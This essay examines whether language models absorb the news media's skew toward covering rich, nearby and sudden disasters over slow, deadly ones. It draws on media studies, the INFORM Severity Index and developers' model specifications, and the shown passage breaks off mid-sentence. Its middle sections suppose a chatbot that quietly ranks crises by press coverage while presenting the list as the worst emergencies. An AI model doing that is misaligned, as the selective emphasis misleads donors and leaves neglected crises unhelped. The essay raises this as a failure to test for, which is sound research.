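# Do language models inherit the news media's skewed sense of which crises matter?

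## What would it mean for a model to misjudge which crises matter?

News organisations report some wars and disasters at great length and barely mention others that are as deadly or deadlier. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, including a great deal of news. A model might therefore pick up the news media's sense of which emergencies are serious and pass it on to people who ask for advice, or to organisations that use the model to sort reports from the field. Researchers have begun to test whether this happens, but their findings conflict, partly because "misjudging a crisis" can mean several things.

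A donor with 200 euros might ask a chatbot which emergencies most deserve the money this month. Specialists find the same question hard, because there is far too little money to meet every need. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for allocating aid, gathers the figures. The United Nations counts 239 million people in need for 2026 and is asking for $33 billion to reach 135 million of them. In 2025 its appeals asked for $47.4 billion and raised $12 billion, about a quarter. At that level of funding, ranking one crisis first means leaving people in another without help.

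Aid agencies have also started to use models. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which takes under an hour instead of up to a day, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Drafting a situation report involves deciding what to put first and what to leave out, though it is very different from ranking the world's emergencies.

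### How a model arrives at an answer

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across very large amounts of text. Nobody marks which facts are important, so the model has more chances to learn about an event described in thousands of articles than one described in a handful. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shapes how it replies, what it declines to say and what it treats as unfair. The model's stored knowledge is whatever it can recall after this training without being given a document.

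Stored knowledge ends at some date, often months before the donor types the question, so many chatbots search the web before answering and draw on the pages they find. A search can turn up reports of last week's flood, but it won't necessarily correct for uneven coverage, since many of those pages are news too. Stored knowledge also still supplies the model's prior, meaning the assumptions it starts with before it processes new evidence, such as whether floods in Chad tend to kill dozens or thousands, or whether Japan usually copes with earthquakes without outside help.

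Post-training may conflict with pretraining. A model can say, when asked directly, that all lives count equally, then give a donor a list of five emergencies that omits the world's worst famine because hardly anyone wrote about it. In that case, the model's stated principle would not reliably predict which crises it lists.

### What people mean when they say that a crisis matters

Severity is how much harm an event does, and urgency is how much is lost if help is delayed. A hunger crisis can be severe for years without any single day being critical, whereas a capsized ferry with forty people in the water is a small disaster but an extremely urgent one. Triage, which means deciding whom to help first when not everyone can be helped at once, requires considering both severity and urgency, along with some idea of whether help would work.

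Importance to a particular reader is another separate idea. Someone with a sister in Manila has good reason to want news of a middling typhoon there before news of a larger disaster elsewhere, and a chatbot that gives her the typhoon first has made no mistake. Newsworthiness is a judgment made by editors, who look for events that are new, sudden, easy to film and close to their audience. A drought in its fourth year can lack all of these qualities even in the week when it kills the most people. Editors' decisions determine coverage, the amount of news published about an event, which researchers usually count in articles or minutes of airtime.

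A model would misjudge which crises matter if it were asked how severe or urgent a crisis is and answered based on how newsworthy it is, without anyone noticing the switch. An editor who leads with a local earthquake isn't making this mistake, because choosing newsworthy stories is an editor's job.

### Knowing less, judging differently, valuing differently

Such a switch could come about in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

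A model may have a knowledge skew, meaning it has less information about some places than others. For example, it might be able to name the towns, hospitals and fault involved in a California earthquake, but say only that several provinces are under water when asked about a flood in Chad. The skew shows up as omissions and as vague or outdated numbers, and giving the model a good document should fix most of it.

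A judgement skew is harder to fix that way, because the model already has the facts but draws different conclusions from them depending on the place. One test is to change only the country's name in a report of two hundred destroyed houses and see whether the model's damage rating changes. When judging damage, a model can raise a false alarm by reporting damage where there is none, or it can miss real damage. The detection rate is the share of truly damaged scenes that it reports as damaged. A model biased towards reporting damage in one country could have both a high detection rate and many false alarms there, so a single accuracy score might hide the problem entirely.

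Some of that movement may be justified, though, which makes tests of judgement skew contentious. The destruction of two hundred houses is likely to do more harm in a country without insurers, spare hospital beds and a civil protection service than in a country with them. The name of a place is therefore evidence of how people will fare, and a model should take it into account. Anyone who runs a name-swapping test has to decide beforehand how much difference the facts warrant, or else ask about something the place should not affect, such as whether a photograph shows a collapsed roof.

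A model has a value skew if it values some people's lives more than others'. It may have the right figures and judge the harm correctly, yet still choose to save ten people in one country over fifteen in another. Researchers express such choices as an exchange rate, which is the number of lives in one country that the model's choices imply are worth one life in another. Giving the model a document about the flood won't change its exchange rate, though further training might.

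If the chatbot leaves a famine off the list, the donor cannot tell whether it had no information about the famine, underrated it, or gave less weight to the people in it.

### What a ranking could be measured against

The death toll is the most obvious measure of how much a crisis matters. Deaths are easy to compare, and few people dispute that they are bad. But a death toll leaves out what survivors have lost, and it arrives late. Drought kills over months through malnutrition and disease, often far from any clinic that would record the cause, so the count is lowest in the first weeks, when help could prevent the most deaths. Places with weak registries undercount deaths even after the crisis ends.

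Aid agencies therefore rely more on the number of people in need. *INFORM Severity Index Concept and Methodology, Version 2026* (Poljanšek, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used way to count them, which places everyone living in the affected area on a scale from 1 to 5. People directly affected by the crisis are at level 2 or above, and people in need are at level 3 or above. At level 3, people have marked gaps in what they eat, or get by only by taking steps they cannot reverse. At level 4, the gaps are severe and deaths are above normal. At level 5, starvation and destitution are evident.

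This scale is inspired by the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which governments and agencies use to grade hunger. The IPC also has five steps, called phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and catastrophe or famine. It works well for droughts but poorly for earthquakes, which may leave food supplies intact. Still, analysts sometimes have no other measure. Poljanšek and colleagues report that analysts in the Sahel often use figures from the IPC, or from a similar regional system, to stand in for needs of every kind, including those caused by conflict and displacement. For Tanzania and Namibia, the IPC analysis that analysts relied on was out of date.

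The INFORM Severity Index tries to put all of this into one number. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre designs the method, and ACAPS, a humanitarian analysis group in Geneva, collects the data and publishes scores every month. ACAPS's *Severity index data collection manual* (2024) lists 31 core indicators in three dimensions. Impact covers the area, the people affected, the displaced and the dead. Conditions covers how many people are in need and how badly off they are. Complexity covers whatever obstructs help, from corruption and weak courts to roadblocks and mines. The index combines them like this:

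severity = 0.7 × (weighted geometric average of impact and conditions) + 0.3 × complexity

Conditions count twice as much as impact in the average. The Joint Research Centre computes the average on reversed scores, so one very bad value raises the result more than a mild value lowers it. ACAPS used to score from 0 to 5 and now scores from 0 to 10.

A crisis's own death toll has surprisingly little weight in the index, about 4 per cent (0.7 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2). The average makes up 70 per cent of the index, and impact has a third of the weight within it. Human impact makes up two thirds of impact, people displaced or killed make up half of human impact, and deaths make up half of that. The figure is rough because geometric averages do not divide into neat shares, and because complexity includes a separate count of people killed across all of a country's crises. Still, a model that ranks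 crises by deaths can disagree sharply with one that ranks them by the index, and both rankings are defensible.

The index also has to measure how bad things are for the people worst off. Suppose that 100 people live in the affected area, with 60 at level 1, 20 at level 2, 14 at level 3, 2 at level 4 and 4 at level 5. The current rule counts people from the highest level down until it reaches 5 per cent of the population. Level 5 gives 4 per cent and level 4 brings the total to 6, so the score for this component is 4. The rule can go badly wrong near the threshold. If just under 5 per cent of people are at level 3 and nobody is at level 2, the count continues down to level 1, and the component is scored as if nobody were suffering. Poljanšek and colleagues propose averaging the levels of the worst-off 5 per cent instead, which would give 4.8 in the example. Under their revision more than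 half of the crises shift, most of them upwards, and international displacement in Yemen goes from 1 to 3.7 on this component even though the refugees' conditions are the same.

The index also comes with a reliability score, which is often low or very low for the most severe crises because fighting keeps data collectors away. The Sahel countries consistently score low. Pakistan, India and Afghanistan also score lower, since populations are hard to count just after a disaster. Sudan, Myanmar, Palestine and Nigeria are exceptions, with medium to high reliability, possibly because there is so much evidence of blocked access there. The score overstates the reliability of some data because it measures a figure's age from the day an analyst logged it, so an old figure that someone logs again counts as new. The index leaves out injuries, illness, physical damage and economic losses altogether for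 lack of data.

These gaps make it harder to test a language model against the severity index. Countries with thin severity data may also have thin news coverage, so the model and the index could agree because both miss the same crises. Poljanšek and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences in score, such as 2.9 against 3.1. The severity index is still the best single comparison available, if only because people who allocate money use it. It makes up a third of the score in a risk index that the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund consults when it chooses which neglected emergencies to support.

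### Need alone, or one's own community first

An index cannot settle whether a person in one country should count for as much as a person in another. Humanitarian organisations follow the principle of impartiality, under which aid goes to people according to need alone, with the most urgent cases first. Sweden's aid agency Sida, for example, uses the INFORM data to divide its money impartially between crises, and also considers how far others are already meeting the need. Impartial aid need not be shared equally, since a rich country that can look after its own injured may properly get nothing.

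The moral argument for impartial aid starts from the idea that where people are born has little to do with what they deserve. Hunger is equally bad on either side of a border. The philosopher Peter Singer gives the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by who could save the child at the cost of a ruined pair of shoes plainly ought to, and Singer asks why it should matter if the child is thousands of miles away and the cost is a donation of the same amount. Distance used to be an excuse because people couldn't do anything about distant suffering, but bank transfers have removed much of that excuse. Impartiality also has a practical benefit. Armed groups let convoys through when they believe the aid favours no side, so an agency that helped its friends first would soon reach fewer people overall.

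The better defences of partiality grant that everyone's life has equal worth but deny that this settles what each of us owes to whom. A father can feed his own daughter before a stranger's without thinking her life is worth more, because his relationship with her creates duties, much as a promise does. On this view, fellow citizens have a weaker relationship of the same kind. They pay into common funds, obey common laws and have committed to insuring one another against misfortune. Someone who has paid into the fund for thirty years therefore has a claim on it that a stranger lacks, however needy the stranger is. Local loyalty also has practical value, since neighbours can reach a collapsed house before any foreign team.

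The usual reply is that looking after one's own works tolerably where communities have similar means and fails where they do not. If every country helps only its own citizens, people in a poor country with a bad drought will get little or no help. Defenders of partiality also have to distinguish real ties, such as a father's to his daughter, from mere tribal preference. Nowak cites a meta-analysis that found people's bias towards their own group to be about a third of a standard deviation, and notes that arbitrary labels are enough to produce such a bias.

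The implications for a chatbot are clearer than the dispute itself. Partiality allows a person to favour those she has ties to, but a language model has no compatriots. If the donor writes that she is Chilean and wants to help Chileans first, a model that does as she asks respects her partiality. If she gives no such instruction and the model, without saying so, favours the countries that English-language newspapers write about most, the result is wrong by the standard of impartiality, and partiality does not excuse it. The favoured community would be the newspapers' audience, which may not include the donor.

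### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers publish documents about how their models should behave, and both touch on this question in general terms. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) include "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" in an unranked list of values that Claude must weigh against one another. They ask Claude to consider how many people a harm affects and how vulnerable they are. They also distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties whose interests it should take into account, and people caught in a disaster will nearly always be third parties. None of these passages mentions countries or distance. A reader can take "all individuals" to include people everywhere, but the clause doesn't explain how to weigh an earthquake in one place against a drought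 in another.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. An earlier version had a heading "Uphold fairness", which the commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old. These commitments are to people in general, so the model or its user has to work out how they apply to a choice between crises.

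The honesty rules may matter more than the fairness rules. Askell and colleagues want Claude's confidence to match the evidence, and they count selective emphasis as a way of creating a false impression. A list that follows newspaper coverage but is presented as a list of the worst emergencies fails that standard, whatever one thinks about partiality. Askell and colleagues also concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match their intentions, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it actually behaves.

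### Three invented crises

Three invented crises illustrate the difficulties such an experiment faces. Crisis A is an earthquake in a rich country, crisis B is a flood in a poor one, and crisis C is a drought.

| | Dead | In need | Articles | Articles per death | Articles per 1,000 in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, earthquake | 300 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 30 | 450 |
| B, flood | 1,500 | 2 million | 1,200 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
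| C, drought | 400 so far | 6 million | 150 | 0.375 | 0.025 |

Deaths rank the crises B, C, A. Need ranks them C, B, A. Coverage ranks them A, B, C, the exact reverse of need. A death in the earthquake gets 80 times as many articles as a death in the drought, and a person in need gets 18,000 times as many. (For wars, researchers often use a similar figure, the attention ratio: news articles about a country's conflict divided by recorded conflict events there.)

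Suppose the chatbot answers the donor's question by ranking the crises A, B, C. Both measures of severity put A last. The article count is the only column of raw figures that gives the chatbot's order, which is good reason to suspect that the ranking reflects news coverage.

It isn't proof, mainly because the model could be ranking by urgency. Suppose that 200 people are alive under the rubble in A and that 50 die each day without rescue. In B, each day of delay leads to 20 deaths as disease spreads through the camps. In C it leads to 10, because most families still have a little grain. Ranking by urgency gives A, B, C, the same order as ranking by coverage. This isn't surprising, since sudden disasters attract cameras and also leave people with hours to live. After four days, however, nobody is left to rescue in A, so it drops to last, while each day of delay in C leads to more deaths as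 the grain runs out. A model that tracks urgency should change its answer within the week, while one that tracks coverage should keep putting A first for as long as the articles keep coming.

The right answer also depends on what is being asked. A, B, C is a sensible answer for a dispatcher with a team of rescue dogs at the airport on the first morning. But the donor asked about giving money this month. Her 200 euros will arrive too late to help dig anyone out, and the rich country can pay for its own excavators, so urgency is a much weaker defence of that answer in her case.

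A model could also match the coverage order by chance. Three crises can be ranked in six ways, so a model that answered at random would match it one time in six. It would match it on ten separate sets of three crises about once in sixty million tries. Matching all ten would therefore rule out luck, but it would not rule out urgency as the explanation unless some of the sets included a sudden disaster that the press had ignored or a slow one that it had followed closely.

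If the pattern survives all of that, a tester can look for its source by giving the model the number of dead and the number in need for each crisis. If the answer changes to C, B, A, the model had lacked the facts. If it stays the same, the tester can move the drought to the rich country and the earthquake to the poor one, allowing for the difference in what each country can do for itself. If the order follows the country more closely than that difference justifies, this suggests a skew in the model's judgement or values. To tell which, the tester can stipulate that a given sum would save exactly 100 lives in either place and ask which place should get it.

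## Does news coverage follow severity, or wealth and distance?

The worry that language models pick up a skewed view of the world's emergencies depends on the premise that news coverage of foreign disasters follows wealth and proximity instead of severity. Media researchers have tested versions of this premise for decades. They have found that a death attracts far more attention in some places than in others, but that deaths raise coverage nearly everywhere. They have also found that distance alone matters less than the premise implies.

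### What makes a foreign event news

Galtung and Ruge's "The structure of foreign news" (1965) is an early and much-cited account of why some foreign events become news. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, cite it for the principle that sudden, dramatic events get more coverage abroad. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, list Adams's "Whose lives count?" (1986), an article on television coverage of natural disasters, among the studies finding that cultural affinity, geographic closeness and economic ties influence coverage. They note that most such studies looked at US outlets.

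Unlike a disaster's drama, its closeness depends on who is reporting it. Their effects on coverage are easy to confuse, because some parts of the world suffer more of the disasters that make poor television. If African droughts get little coverage in Europe, the reason could be that they happen in Africa, that they happen in poor countries, or that they are droughts. Researchers have to separate these possibilities before they can conclude that the press is biased against a place.

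### Which disasters make news abroad

Fetzer and Garg ran the largest of the recent tests, posted as a preprint in January 2025 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They used 135 million news articles from 466 outlets in 123 countries, with at most five outlets per country so that Europe's many local papers would not dominate. The articles came from the Europe Media Monitor, a European Commission system that collects online news and tags each article with the country it is mainly about. The disaster data came from EM-DAT, an international database that many such studies use.

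Accounts of the study differ on how many disasters it covers. The preprint gives 3,769, as does the University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) for the published version. In the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), Fetzer says "over 2,600". The preprint's total seems to include technological disasters such as transport accidents, which might explain the difference.

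Fetzer and Garg measured how much foreign media increased their coverage of a country in the three days after a disaster began there. They first subtracted each outlet's usual coverage of that country and any swings in world news that day. In the preprint, an earthquake raised coverage by 7.4 per cent on average, a technological disaster by 2.9 per cent, a wildfire by 2.1 per cent and a storm by 1.3 per cent. These figures look small because they are based on all articles about the country, including those on football and elections. Fetzer and Garg found no systematic rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

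The result for droughts is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlike an earthquake, a drought has no clear first day, so coverage could build over months without jumping within three days. Fetzer and Garg found the same pattern with a window of a week on either side, but a week is very short for a drought. They also set statistically weak estimates for individual disasters to zero, which could hide many small rises. The result for floods is more convincing, since most floods begin on a particular day.

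Coverage also rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, even when Fetzer and Garg controlled for the type of disaster. More deaths brought more coverage in nearly every country's media, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Relative to the usual response, it was strongest in countries whose media generally give little coverage to disasters abroad.

*Which natural disasters get covered?* (McBride, 2026) includes a letter to the US radio network NPR from someone who had seen reports of wildfires in Spain and France but found almost nothing on NPR about severe monsoon floods in western India. The difference this person noticed could equally reflect a preference for fires over floods or for Europe over India. US outlets did cover flooding in Nepal that year, which had killed more than 1,100 people and left another 4,000 missing (The New Republic, 2026). Nepal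 is poor and far from the United States, so a high enough death toll can get a disaster covered despite poverty and distance.

### Wealth, ties and distance

Some of the best evidence that news coverage is skewed comes from British newspapers. In *Analyzing Geographic Bias of Newspaper Articles Reporting Global Climate Disasters*, Kong and Purves extracted place names from reports on climate-related disasters between 2000 and 2023 in five national papers, including the *Guardian*, the *Times* and the *Financial Times*. According to the University of Zurich's *The hidden geography of climate news*, a country's wealth and its trade with the UK influenced coverage more than the disasters that struck it. The papers also tended to be vaguer about distant disasters, naming only a state or a capital, and named smaller places mostly in Europe and North America.

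Kong and Purves compared coverage with how often disasters happen, not with how severe they are. An editor who gives one country's catastrophic flood more space than another country's ten minor floods is not being unfair.

Cai and colleagues did take deaths into account. They studied 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks that began and ended in the first half of 2020, and searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French for reports on them. They selected candidate articles by keyword, then used the language model GPT-3.5 to classify whether each was about the event, based on its title and first three sentences. The 27,441 articles that remained were spread very unevenly across the events. The median event had 13 articles in English and none in French, while the most heavily covered one had 2,405 in English.

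In their data, the number of articles about a disaster only loosely follows the number of deaths. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person and got 2,617 articles, almost as many as Cyclone Amphan in India, where it killed 90. Storm Gloria killed four people in Spain and got 1,046 articles, while an earthquake in Turkey that killed 41 got 1,100.

Cai and colleagues then tested 47 possible explanations for the average number of articles per event in each country. For US coverage of disasters, the number of deaths had the largest effect. The country's GDP also mattered, and once they accounted for it, being in Africa made no significant difference. They estimate that a disaster in Nigeria has to kill ten times as many people as one in Russia to get the same attention in US media, and a terrorist attack 21 times as many. Across the wider set of reporting countries,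 trade with the affected country had a significant effect on coverage of attacks in all three languages, but not on coverage of disasters.

If Cai and colleagues are right, Africa's low coverage has more to do with GDP than with geography, though a Nigerian flood gets few articles in either case. But their data cover only six months, during which Covid-19 crowded out much other news, and they replaced missing death tolls with the average. They also left out droughts and famines, so their result can't show whether the press neglects the slow disasters that are common in Africa.

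Fetzer and Garg tested whether ties between countries, including distance, language, religion, colonial history and trade, help explain coverage. On their own, these ties explained only about 0.5 per cent of the variation in how much coverage rose after a disaster. The disaster's type, death toll and duration explained about 12 per cent, and all the factors together explained about 19 per cent. The increase suggests that ties matter mainly by changing how strongly the media respond to deaths. This effect was clearest for social ties, measured by the number of Facebook friendships between two countries relative to the number of users in each, and for genetic similarity between the two populations. Fetzer takes genetic similarity to be a sign of close historical ties rather than a cause of coverage.

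They then used their model to predict coverage of imaginary storms. In German media, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh would get about the same rise in coverage as one that kills 62 in Mexico or 43 in Italy. In Indian media, 45 deaths in Bangladesh would have the same effect as 100 in Mexico or Italy. The skew therefore differs between countries' media. Distance can't explain the German figures, because Bangladesh is closer to Germany than Mexico is.

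These ratios are modest, but they compare percentage rises, and some countries normally get much more coverage than others. If German outlets usually publish 200 articles a day about Italy and 10 about Bangladesh, a 5 per cent rise means ten extra articles a day about Italy and one extra article every two days about Bangladesh. The gaps in the total amount of text about each disaster are therefore likely to be larger than the ratios suggest. This may also be why Kong and Purves find that trade matters, while Fetzer and Garg find that it hardly does. If British papers write more about trading partners all year round, a method that subtracts normal coverage will remove most of the effect of trade.

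Results for German newspapers are more mixed. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (Madureira, Niekler and colleagues, 2026) grouped almost 55,000 articles about landslides abroad, published from 2000 to 2024, into 4,567 "news events", each a run of days with articles about landslides in one country. It compared these with the landslides recorded in EM-DAT and with a World Bank model that predicts how often landslides happen. Europe had 36 per cent of the news events but only about 8 per cent of the landslides on either measure. High-income countries had 48 per cent of the news events, compared with 17 per cent of the landslides in EM-DAT and 28 per cent of those predicted by the World Bank model.

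Yet most countries got about as much coverage as their landslides would predict. This was true of 85 per cent of countries in the Global South when measured against EM-DAT, and 66 per cent when measured against the World Bank model. The shortfall in coverage was largest for middle-income countries and for Asia, while coverage of low-income countries as a group fell between the levels the two measures would predict.

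Madureira and colleagues also suggest a reason other than bias for some of Europe's overrepresentation. German papers probably report small landslides nearby, such as one that blocks an Alpine road, which are too minor for EM-DAT to record. The study counts each landslide as one news event, whether it blocks a road or buries a village in Nepal. The count therefore shows which countries' landslides German readers hear about, but not how much coverage each death receives.

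EM-DAT also has gaps, which probably make press coverage look fairer than it is. The database draws partly on press agencies, and landslide inventories in general are more complete where authorities have the means to report. A disaster that nobody reported may be missing from the database as well as the news, in which case none of these studies would count it as neglected.

### How severity can come first while coverage stays unequal

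Two studies of US outlets seem to contradict the premise that news coverage is skewed. Jeong and Lee (2019), in *What determines international disaster coverage in the US news media?*, examined how ten outlets covered foreign disasters between 1996 and 2013, over a four-week period. They found that severity was the most consistent and significant influence. Trade, distance, GDP, military spending and political rights also affected coverage, but their effects changed over time. *The Sky Is Falling*, a study of how three major US newspapers covered 292 disasters from 2004 to 2014, found that severity was the only consistent predictor of coverage. Neither distance nor the degree of relevance between countries predicted any of the variation.

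Jeong and Lee measured severity by deaths and by financial losses, which weakens the contrast because losses are larger where property is expensive. A storm that wrecks a thousand houses in Japan costs far more than one that wrecks a thousand houses in Haiti. Some of what they count as an effect of severity could therefore be an effect of wealth.

Deaths can be the best predictor of coverage even if some deaths get more coverage than others. A hypothetical newspaper prints ten articles for every death in country A and one for every death in country B. Each country has three disasters, which kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people.

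| Deaths | Articles if in A | Articles if in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, which researchers often use for numbers that vary this much, deaths explain about 73 per cent of the variation in coverage and the country explains the other 27. Severity is therefore the stronger predictor, even though the newspaper gives a death in B a tenth of the attention it gives a death in A.

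This does not resolve the whole disagreement. If a disaster's location strongly affected coverage in the newspapers studied in *The Sky Is Falling*, the measures of distance and relevance should have shown some sign of it. Either those newspapers were fairer than most, or location acted through something else, such as GDP, or 292 disasters were too few to reveal the effect. But *The Sky Is Falling* agrees with Fetzer and Garg's results in finding no effect of distance, which is the part of the premise with the weakest support.

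In 2007 the economists Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, estimated how unequal the attention per death was on US television. They used 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002 and recorded whether each one appeared on the evening news of ABC, CBS, NBC or, from 1995, CNN. About one in ten did. In simplified form, their model was:

chance of coverage = *a* × ln(deaths) + effect of disaster type + effect of place + other factors

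Here ln is the natural logarithm. Two disasters have the same chance of coverage when extra deaths in one make up for its less newsworthy type or place. The number of times more deaths it needs is:

ratio of deaths = exp(gap between the two effects ÷ *a*)

The estimate of *a* was about 0.06, so a tenfold rise in deaths added roughly 14 percentage points to the chance of coverage. The gap between volcanoes and food shortages was 64 points, so a food shortage would need more than four tenfold rises in deaths to close it. This is how Eisensee and Strömberg reached their most famous number, that 38,920 people have to die in a food shortage for every person who dies in a volcanic disaster to get the same chance of coverage.

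| Type of disaster | Share on the evening news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

They made the same calculation by continent, holding the type of disaster constant. For each death in a European disaster, a disaster needed 3 deaths in South or Central America, 43 in Asia, 45 in Africa and 91 in the Pacific to have the same chance of coverage. The difference between Asia and Africa was negligible in this comparison. The networks covered 13 per cent of Asian disasters and only 4 per cent of African ones because Africa had more droughts and food shortages, which were less likely to be covered.

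Writers often misquote these numbers, partly because the paper's introduction differs from its tables. The introduction gives the ratio of 40,000 for droughts, but the tables give it for food shortages. The introduction also compares Africa with Eastern Europe, while the tables use Europe as a whole. Cai and colleagues repeat the comparison with Eastern Europe and suggest that the Cold War might help explain the difference in coverage.

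The exact ratios are not very reliable. The data contain only 38 food shortages, and because the formula is exponential, small errors in the estimates become large errors in the ratios. The estimated gap between earthquakes and food shortages is 59 points, with a standard error of 10, which gives a ratio of about 17,000. Lowering the gap by one standard error gives 3,300, and raising it by one gives 90,000. The table's ranking is more reliable, at least at the extremes, and it agrees with what Fetzer and Garg found in newer data from many more countries.

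News coverage rises with deaths almost everywhere, but coverage per death varies greatly. It is higher for sudden and spectacular disasters, and for disasters in richer countries or countries with close ties to the outlet's home country. Wealth and ties matter more than physical distance, and the skew differs between countries' media.

Deaths are only one part of severity. Eisensee and Strömberg also looked at the number of people affected, meaning those injured, homeless or needing immediate help. In estimates that include disasters with incomplete records, ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by about ten percentage points, while ten times as many people affected raised it by only three. News coverage is therefore an especially poor guide to the severity of a crisis that leaves millions in need but kills relatively few.

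### The Olympics as a natural experiment

Eisensee and Strömberg mainly asked whether news coverage changes which disasters get help from the US government. They begin with two storms in India. The first struck at a quiet time for news, killing 250 people and affecting 40,000. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American relief. About a year later, in May 1999, another storm killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims got no US relief.

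Two storms are too few to prove that news coverage increases relief, and a simple comparison of covered and uncovered disasters can't prove it either. The worst disasters attract more coverage and more aid, so the two would go together even if coverage had no effect on officials. Officials may also alert journalists to disasters they already plan to help with. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed the amount of coverage but was otherwise unrelated to the disaster or the relief decision.

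Eisensee and Strömberg used competing news, which changes how much coverage a disaster gets without changing how severe it is. An evening bulletin has a fixed length, so a big story at home leaves less room for a flood abroad. The Olympics are especially useful because their dates are fixed years in advance. Eisensee and Strömberg also measured general "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical bulletin gave to its top three items, averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. On the day of the verdict in the O.J. Simpson murder trial in 1995, the top three items took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour programme, the most of any day that year.

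The method, known as instrumental variables, has two steps. The first measures how competing news affects coverage. A disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points when the top three news items took 2.4 minutes longer, and by 5 points during the Olympics. The researchers compared disasters within the same country, allowing for the type of disaster, the year and the month, and checked that neither measure of competing news was related to the number of people killed or affected.

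In the second step, they looked at relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, then the part of the US aid agency USAID that usually responded first. The office gave relief in about 19 per cent of the disasters. The same 2.4 minutes of extra competing news lowered the chance of relief by 3 percentage points, and the Olympics lowered it by 6. A disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster at the busiest time for news in the data needed about six times as many deaths as one at the quietest.

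Dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage gives the effect of coverage itself. For news pressure, 3 divided by 4 is 0.75, close to the paper's 0.74. Using both measures together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a news story raises the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25.

That figure applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening. A catastrophe like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have got relief without television coverage, and many small disasters would have got none even with it. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raises the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points.

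One objection is that a big story might distract officials as well as journalists, so an ambassador following a war may overlook a flood whether or not it is on television. To test this, Eisensee and Strömberg removed the busiest third of periods in each year. Their estimate of the effect of coverage barely changed, although the smaller sample made some of the underlying results statistically insignificant. They also removed the four summer Olympics that had caused political disputes, and the link between the Games and relief was just as strong.

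The objection still has some force. The estimate based on the Olympics alone is 1.1, which would mean that a news story raises the chance of relief by 110 percentage points, more than the possible maximum of 100. The excess may well be due to chance, because the estimates are imprecise, but we would also expect it if the Games reduced relief in some way besides crowding out the news.

Eisensee and Strömberg found news stories by matching keywords such as a country's name and "earthquake". Cai and colleagues found that this method made many mistakes when they adapted it to online articles from 2020. For one event, only about a fifth of the articles it selected were relevant. Similar mistakes in the television data could have inflated the 68-point estimate, but they would hardly affect the finding that relief fell during the Olympics, because that comparison doesn't depend on identifying stories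 about the disaster.

The evidence that coverage influenced relief is therefore strong, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But relief depended about equally on the number of people killed and the number affected, whereas coverage depended mostly on deaths. The networks covered only 4 per cent of droughts, yet 30 per cent of droughts got relief, compared with 21 per cent of earthquakes. Aid officials evidently had other sources of information, which made up for at least some of the networks' neglect.

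## How could uneven coverage shape a model's judgment?

Like those relief officials, a language model has sources besides the news, because its training text includes encyclopedias, research papers and aid agencies' reports. Uneven coverage can distort its judgment only if news supplies much of its training text about a crisis, the model remembers heavily covered places better than others, and what it remembers affects how it interprets new evidence. Post-training and web search can then change the answer before a user sees it.

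### How much of the training text is news

Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training text, so researchers study open collections instead. Most of these come from Common Crawl, an archive of copied web pages. Common Crawl also keeps a separate news archive, which holds 1.36 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026, according to *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026). Those articles contain about 1.2 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. FineWeb, the open training collection that Li, Haider and colleagues examine in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), has over 15 trillion tokens of English text. The whole news archive is about 8 per cent of that size, and only 37 per cent of its articles are in English. This comparison gives a sense of scale but not the share of news in FineWeb, which comes from Common Crawl's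 main archive.

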